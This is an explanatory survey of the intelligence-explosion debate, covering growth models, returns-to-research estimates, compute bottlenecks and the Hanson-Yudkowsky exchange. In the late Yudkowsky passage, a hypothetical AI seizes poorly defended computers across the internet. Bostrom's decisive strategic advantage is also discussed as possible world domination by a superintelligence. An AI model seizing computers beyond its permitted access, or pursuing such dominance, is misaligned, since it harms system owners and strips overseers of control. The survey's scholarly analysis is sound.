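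Defeaters would prevent the creation of more intelligent systems even if the design premises are true. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others involve motives, since people might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

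### Returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treated proportionality as a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, any of which would make it more intelligent. The result depends on how much intelligence it gains and whether it can keep reinvesting those gains.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k but no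 delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it yields. Ord has since analysed this for AI and found that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time per round falls rapidly towards zero.

Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor to describe three views of AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon slows to a halt. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of economic growth. He attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who expected the economy's doubling time to fall to between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round of self-improvement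 is short, because the AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was likely, and he drew much of his evidence from human evolution. By his dates, *Homo erectus* evolved about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million years after that. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

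Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he concluded that better mental algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Evolution improved brains from outside at a roughly constant level of skill, whereas an AI that improved itself would become a better designer as it went. He reasoned that if evolution's steady pressure produced steady gains, a designer that kept getting better should produce accelerating ones.

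Fossils are not enough to determine how strong this effect would be. Nobody has measured how much intelligence improved in either period, and natural selection may have come to favour intelligence more strongly over time, in which case the later gains took more selection pressure than their dates suggest. Yudkowsky replied that returns cannot have fallen too far, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of becoming universal, and in a population of 500,000 it takes about 875 generations to do so. But he conceded that small gains in intelligence may have brought disproportionately large reproductive benefits if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, and that very little can be inferred from the growth in brain size about how large the returns were.

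Engineers might also find different steps hard than evolution did. Yudkowsky expected them to have an easier time at every step, because they can plan. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, since a partly formed wheel is useless. Planning makes engineers less likely to get stuck where evolution did not, but evolution never went beyond the human level, where the argument for superintelligence begins. Yudkowsky has good evidence against the view that each gain in intelligence must always take exponentially more hardware. That evidence does not show that k stays above 1 once machines have overtaken people, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

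### Whether intelligence can be improved on its own

François Chollet gave a different argument against proportionality in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He thought that civilisation as a whole may one day build a superhuman AI, but that this AI would be no more able to build a better one by itself than any single person is today.

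Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered this, and most of the rest of the essay, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In the real world, a coin that has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times will probably keep landing heads more often. A method that learns such patterns beats guessing almost everywhere, so some methods can be much more general than others in practice.

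Yudkowsky disputed the claim that no mind can get far beyond its situation. He pointed out that chimpanzees also have bodies and environments, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. The limited range of human ability is little evidence for the claim either, because all people have nearly the same brain design. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go.

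AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. In Go the rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result, so the program could run millions of perfect experiments very cheaply. Someone testing a new way to train an AI has to pay for the training and may not be sure afterwards whether the result is better. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between the two cases, though he allowed that someone might argue for one.

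Chollet's other argument was that existing systems that improve themselves, such as science, military empires and personal investments, tend to grow linearly or level off, because as one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Physics, for example, arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before, even though later physicists had more to build on. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed this on bureaucracies that a single AI would not have. He also thought the graph of world economic output was enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially.

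Economic growth is a good counterexample to Chollet's rule, but it does not show that an explosion would happen. On Yudkowsky's own scale, the world economy is a case of combustion, with k only slightly above 1. His more useful point concerns AI researchers who could think 1,000 times faster but whose experiments still took time on computers. He guessed that their progress might speed up by a factor of 50. The kind of bottleneck Chollet described would prevent the rest of the gain, but the speed-up would still be enormous.

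In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agrees that people can accelerate any kind of problem-solving and that recursive self-improvement is real. He objects to the idea that the process runs away, so his argument allows for AI to speed up AI research considerably before something else holds it back.

### Harder ideas and slower parts

The most detailed criticism of the growth premise came from Thorstad (2022), a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level. He disputed only the claim that their intelligence would then accelerate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond the average person's. He called the assumptions about growth "implausible" in the working paper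 and "undersupported" in the version for *Philosophical Studies*. The second claim is easier to defend because it requires only that the arguments for those assumptions fail.

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since many quantities accelerate for a while and then stop. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad finds Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person far too weak as evidence. It covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

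Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put in vastly more labour and money. This counts against Bostrom, who assumed that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that they became easier to improve as they became more powerful. Thorstad adds that using AI systems as researchers would not solve the problem, because the discoveries themselves get harder.

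Defenders can accept all of this and still expect an explosion, because research effort can grow faster than the problem gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the one before. If a doubling also lets AI do four times as much research per month, the next doubling will take half as long. If it lets AI do only one and a half times as much, the next doubling will take a third longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, treats diminishing returns as an obstacle that the feedback may or may not overcome. Thorstad acknowledges that many models on the other side already include diminishing returns. His figures show that returns diminish, but not that the feedback would be too weak to compensate.

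Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Chess and Go are weak evidence because he measures performance in Elo points, and a steady gain in Elo means exponentially improving odds of winning. Weather prediction does not have this problem, but even there the figures describe gains from more hardware, and an AI that found better algorithms could improve on the same hardware.

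The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the last tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part might be building chip factories or waiting for experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that improve by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose the most promising hypothesis more often, but each test took the same time for every agent. An agent that always chose the most promising hypothesis could be at most ten times as fast as one that deliberately chose it a tenth of the time and otherwise picked at random. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, even the agent that always chose the most promising hypothesis needed about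 95 times as long to finish.

Luuk's ceiling assumes that intelligence cannot make a test shorter, which defenders of the explosion dispute. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, suggests that a clever AI might learn what it needs from much smaller experiments instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. He concedes that nobody can know in advance how many slow experiments have such shortcuts. Luuk concedes that trial and error can go much faster in purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, so his argument applies more strongly to inventing new materials or medicines than to improving software, although large training runs also take time.

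Physical limits rule out endless improvement, but few defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis claim that improvement would be endless. Chalmers accepted that physics sets a ceiling and argued only that human brains are probably far below it. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, describes it as rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacked, and he could accept much of it, since he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

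Loosemore counts even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human intelligence as "an explosion of sorts". A climb that slow would avoid many of the objections about bottlenecks, but it would also leave decades to notice and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky was alarmed largely because he thought there would be no such time.

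## The mathematics of the feedback loop

Whether self-improvement would take a century or a few months depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. Researchers have tried to express this in equations, most of which make the rate of improvement depend on the AI's current capability. Small differences between the equations determine whether growth gradually slows down or becomes infinite on a particular date.

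### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote the speed at which a system becomes smarter as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

- dI/dt is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, rises over time.
- O is optimisation power, the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort.
- R is recalcitrance, which measures how strongly the system resists being made smarter.

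Doubling the effort, O, doubles the speed of improvement, and doubling the recalcitrance, R, halves it. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system does most of the work on itself, O rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. If R stays constant, the system then improves at a rate proportional to I, so its intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest.

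Recalcitrance might also fall as the system improves, as Bostrom inferred from the steady doubling of computer capacity. If every doubling takes the same effort, the step from 100 to 200 is no harder than the step from 1 to 2 but gains a hundred times as much, so R is proportional to 1/I. The system's own effort still rises with I, so the two effects multiply and dI/dt is proportional to I². If I starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 a year, it reaches 2 after six months, 10 after 0.9 of a year and 100 after 0.99 of a year, and in this model it passes every finite level before the year is over. Growth that becomes infinite in a finite time is called singular.

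Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The extra difficulty then cancels the extra effort, so intelligence rises by roughly the same amount each year and there is no explosion.

Benthall thought that high recalcitrance was likely because every kind of intelligence depends on prediction. He described an ideal predictor that starts with some beliefs about how the world works and revises them as evidence comes in. Such a system could make its calculations more accurate only until they were exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. To improve its starting beliefs it would have to collect data, which takes more than rewriting its own code. He concluded that people worried about AI should focus on who controls data and hardware.

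The limits he described are real, but he did not show that any system is close to them. A program that wastes 99.9% of its computation could become a thousand times faster on the same chips before reaching the hardware's limit. He also conceded that the difficulty of getting more data and chips depends on the system's surroundings, and that his argument was not decisive. No one can settle the matter by measuring R, because Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance.

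### The growth exponent

All three cases fit one equation:

dA/dt = kA^m

In the equation dA/dt = kA^m, A is the AI's capability or efficiency, k sets the overall pace, and m is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly the rate of progress depends on A. When A doubles, the rate of progress is multiplied by 2^m. If the system's own effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, then constant recalcitrance gives m = 1, recalcitrance proportional to 1/I gives m = 2, and recalcitrance proportional to I gives m = 0.

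If A starts at 1 and m is not 1, the solution is A = [1 + (1 − m)kt]^(1/(1 − m)), where t is the time. When m is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((m − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. With k = 0.7 a year, three values of m give very different results:

| Years | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
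| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 2.86 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The doubling times show why. When m = 1, every doubling takes about a year. When m = 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the one before. When m = 1.5, the first doubling takes ten months and each later one takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2.86 years. Raising k speeds up growth in all three cases, but the curves for m = 1 and m = 0.5 still never reach infinity in finite time. The exponent alone therefore does not determine whether takeoff would be fast or slow.

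The 1960 model that extrapolated the world's population to infinity was singular too. Ord cites later work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which means m = 2 in the equation above. That pattern did not last, but Ord argues that a singular equation may still describe part of a period of growth better than an exponential one, even though something will stop the growth before the equation reaches infinity.

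### Where the exponent comes from

To get a value for m, economists start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economies need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. It is known as a semi-endogenous growth model, and its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In the AI versions, it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work the software does with a given amount of computing.
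- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda) describes the "stepping on toes" effect. Two teams that work at the same time may make the same discovery or get in each other's way, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 2^λ. If λ is 0.6, that is about 1.5.
- β (beta) describes the "fishing out" effect. People find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β if the number of researchers stays the same.

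In this model, a positive β represents Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, m is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress cannot even stay exponential.

AI changes this because better software also increases the number of researchers. If AI systems do all the research on a stock of computing power C, the amount of labour is L = CA. A program that runs twice as efficiently gives its owner twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives:

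dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant that takes the place of k. The growth exponent is m = 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, m is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 1.32. The net effect is that the growth rate rises by 15% per doubling.

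In this model the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He treats the model as a kind of lower bound, because the AI systems could also put some of their effort into making their successors smarter.

### Estimating the returns to research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate from history. λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The growth exponent is above 1 exactly when this ratio is above 1.

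Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two copies, and after the next doubling it can run four. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling requires:

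| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the last row, the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, and the model's value goes to infinity after eight months. Progress that eventually fizzles out can also be fast at first. If returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold within a year.

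Authors use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the growth exponent m, while Eth and Davidson's r is the returns to research, λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but they are equal only at the threshold or when β is 1. Returns of 2 could come from λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, which gives m = 1.4, or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, which gives m = 1.2. An estimate of the returns therefore shows whether growth would accelerate but not how sharply.

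Eth and Davidson took their main estimate from the research group Epoch, which compared the efficiency of image-recognition software between 2012 and 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. Epoch estimated the returns at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A cruder comparison across all kinds of algorithms gave about 4, because their efficiency had grown by 28% a year and the number of programmers by about 7%.

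Most of these figures are above 1, but they don't measure exactly what matters here. The image-recognition estimate, for example, concerns the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson thought the true returns might be higher, because better training combines with other improvements, such as better tools built around the model, and because software also gains abilities that efficiency figures miss. They guessed that each of these two factors might double the estimate, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

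They then lowered the range to between about 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made all of this past progress while their computing power was growing. Some of the progress may have come from the extra chips, which let people run more experiments and try algorithms that work only at a larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns under less steady conditions as future work. The threshold lies well inside the lowered range, so on these figures an explosion is possible but far from certain.

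Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the need for experiments to the model. They gave thinking a weight α between 0 and 1 and experiments the remainder, which made the returns λα/β. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns were 1.5. If thinking and experiments count equally, α is 0.5 and the returns fall to 0.75, so the explosion becomes a fizzle. Their median estimate of the returns was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that the returns would shrink with every doubling and reach zero when software could improve no further, so any explosion in their model eventually ends.

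These models also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the people doing the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same computing power must cover more tasks. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

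Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and those on efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about these inputs. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest improvement and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

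### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of one input can largely do without more of the other, but if it is below 1, the laboratory needs both.

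If the elasticity is above 1, growth explodes when λ exceeds β, the condition already derived. Davidson and Houlden assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, which is why they multiplied λ by the weight of thinking. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of computing limits how much research even an unlimited number of AI researchers can do. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

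They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responded by buying far more computing per researcher could probably use one in place of the other. In the simplest version of the analysis, the elasticity was 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

For the second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. To estimate how many such experiments each company could run, they divided its research computing by the amount it used for training. Because models kept growing, each near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable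 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking without more experiments produces no progress.

Neither result is reliable. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. If the first version described research correctly, accounting for the size of the models should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

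The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3, a leading system in 2020, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This helps if small experiments remain informative, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because the same algorithms make those larger too. Eth and Davidson pointed out that OpenAI had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu allowed for such shortcuts, but showed that a shortcut that saves the same proportion of computing power every time does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from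 small experiments.

### Loops that pass through other industries

This section has so far treated the supply of computing power as fixed, but better AI could also help to design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which progress in one field of research makes research in the others more productive. They also included a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

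This makes an explosion easier to reach, because software research no longer has to sustain itself alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, AI took over all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not reverse this result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The result depends heavily on this condition, and the tasks hardest for AI may also be the slowest to automate.

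Improvements also spread between competing companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a reproduction number that works like Yudkowsky's k, with a threshold of 1. The number is the extra research productivity from a capability gain divided by the rate at which further gains become harder. Suppose each gain at one company leads to 0.6 of a further gain there and 0.5 of one at a rival, and the same is true of gains at the rival. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but each gain would lead to 1.1 further gains in total, so the two companies together would have an accelerating loop.

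Burtsev also warns against treating fast progress as proof of such a loop. A company that doubles its research budget may improve its AI systems faster without changing the reproduction number in his basic model. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress at first. Telling the two apart would require measuring how much each generation of AI helps build the next.

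### How long each round takes

The equations for singular growth treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain took effect immediately, but someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time. He compares it with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. A step in AI development might take months or years.

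If growth happens in steps of a fixed length, it cannot be singular, meaning that it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year if A starts at 1. If the gain instead arrives only once a year, so that each year A becomes A + A², the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. The number of digits roughly doubles with each further step, which is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date because only a finite number of steps have happened and each added a finite amount. The same would be true of a more explosive formula. Ord shows that no growth is singular once the steps have a minimum length, although many models of self-improvement treat all growth faster than exponential as singular.

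Growth can become singular only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, described how this might happen. In Ord's version of his example, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three. The times add up to four years, by which point the researchers have completed infinitely many doublings.

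The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also included the money spent on machines. Computing costs were halving about every four years, and he reasoned that they would halve every two years once machines did as much computer science research as people. If people spent enough in the first year to match the whole human research community, his equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long. He wrote that infinite results usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that this one depended on engineers continuing to find new technologies to make computing cheaper. He still thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity very likely within the 11 years.

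Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to more than any finite limit. If the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation brings an astronomically large gain. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, there is a singularity even if every generation adds only one unit to A.

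Growth can meet Ord's conditions and still be slow in practice. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, but it is about a century.

Forethought is more optimistic than Ord that generation times could shrink in this way. Suppose that training a new model takes two months and better algorithms make training thirty times as efficient. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use a factor of three to shorten training and the remaining factor of ten to build a larger model. If they repeated this, training times could approach zero. Ord expects the times to reach a floor, because the shortest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but without a better model those gains will probably run out soon. Designing better training takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making machines takes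 decades. More money does not remove such a floor. Burtsev finds that, however much a company spends, an extra gain cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number in one development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of a year, the gain could grow by at most 50% a year.

Ord thinks this makes a climb in several phases quite plausible:

1. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at roughly the present rate.
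2. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. As the system approaches some limit, growth slows and capability levels off.

Chip design, the type of algorithm or a lack of suitable training data could stop progress far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows, so two explosions might end at very different levels.

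Observers in the second phase would find it hard to tell how growth would continue. Ord shows that monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, and continue in the same pattern forever, without becoming singular, although many people would suspect singular growth. Measurements over a limited period cannot show which kind of growth is happening, because growth might slow down or accelerate further just after they end. Even with simple equations, the early differences are small. In the earlier example with k = 0.7, the three systems stood at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4 after a year, and errors in measuring AI capability could easily hide such differences. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

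He does not find his results reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and left the shape of the curve unchanged, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

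## The dispute over speed and over who would lead

How fast AI would improve and whether one project would leave the rest of the world behind are separate questions, although writers on takeoff have often answered them together. A whole economy could speed up while dozens of companies stayed roughly level, and a tenfold speed-up of research would matter enormously whether one company or twenty had it. One laboratory could also pull ahead slowly, over decades, if it kept its methods secret.

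### From a fast takeoff to a decisive advantage

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his reasons. As AI reaches human level, its new abilities attract money and talent. Later the system reaches the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement and each gain speeds up the next.

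Bostrom also expected the project to find unused resources. In a hardware overhang, programmers discover the last missing idea so late that the world already has enough chips to run a far better mind than the first one, and the project can make its system many times larger by buying them. He described a similar content overhang, in which an AI that could read as well as a person, but much faster, could quickly become more capable by reading the whole internet.

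A good objection in the discussion in *Superintelligence 6* is that a system that reads very fast would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and that its makers would already have bought any hardware that helped. Developers did roughly this with language models, training them on much of the public internet and on the largest computers they could afford while the models were still far below human level at most things. One kind of overhang remains, though. Training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained a new model can run a very large number of copies as soon as it is finished.

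The guide also illustrates how far a successful company can be from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google saves 0.05% of its working time, so it makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster. Nearly everything else that helps Google improve comes from outside the company, and much of it is also available to Google's rivals.

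In his next chapter, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. In past technology races, the runner-up usually trailed by a few months or a few years. For example, the United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will have finished before a rival six months behind has started. A six-month lead matters little if takeoff lasts decades, and several projects will probably advance together. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could have either outcome.

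The United States had a four-year monopoly on atomic weapons and did not take over the world, so a lead in time does not necessarily bring domination. Bostrom answered that fear of risk, moral scruples and internal disagreement hold governments back, and that a superintelligence might have none of these. His argument that speed would bring power therefore depends partly on the AI's goals.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

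Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued over both questions on a blog they shared. MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up, without having become radically productive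 even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He then listed what affects how far ahead the best competitor finishes. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when rivals share standards, need each other's products or can copy each other. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not.

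Yudkowsky expected a self-rewriting AI to either stall or improve explosively, because steady improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also thought a stalled AI could leap forward, for instance by acquiring more hardware. An AI on a thousand processors might need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements, then gain ten thousand times the computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on all the new hardware. He expected another jump once the AI understood AI research well enough to redesign itself completely.

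On timing, Yudkowsky pointed out that a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He called that a narrow range compared with all possible timescales, and concluded that a foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century. Hanson replied that he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Hanson was right to object, because the argument treats every timescale as equally likely and doesn't account for how hard it is to find better designs. Yudkowsky himself called the argument naive and added that his case did not need a one-week foom, since a two-year one would be enough.

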